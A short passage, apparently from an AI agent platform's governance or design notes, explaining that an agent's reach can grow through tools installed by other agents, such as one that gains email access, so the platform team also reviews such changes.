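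The agent's reach can also grow while its permissions stay the same, for example if another agent that installs its tools gains access to email. The platform team therefore also has to review changes to agents that install these tools.
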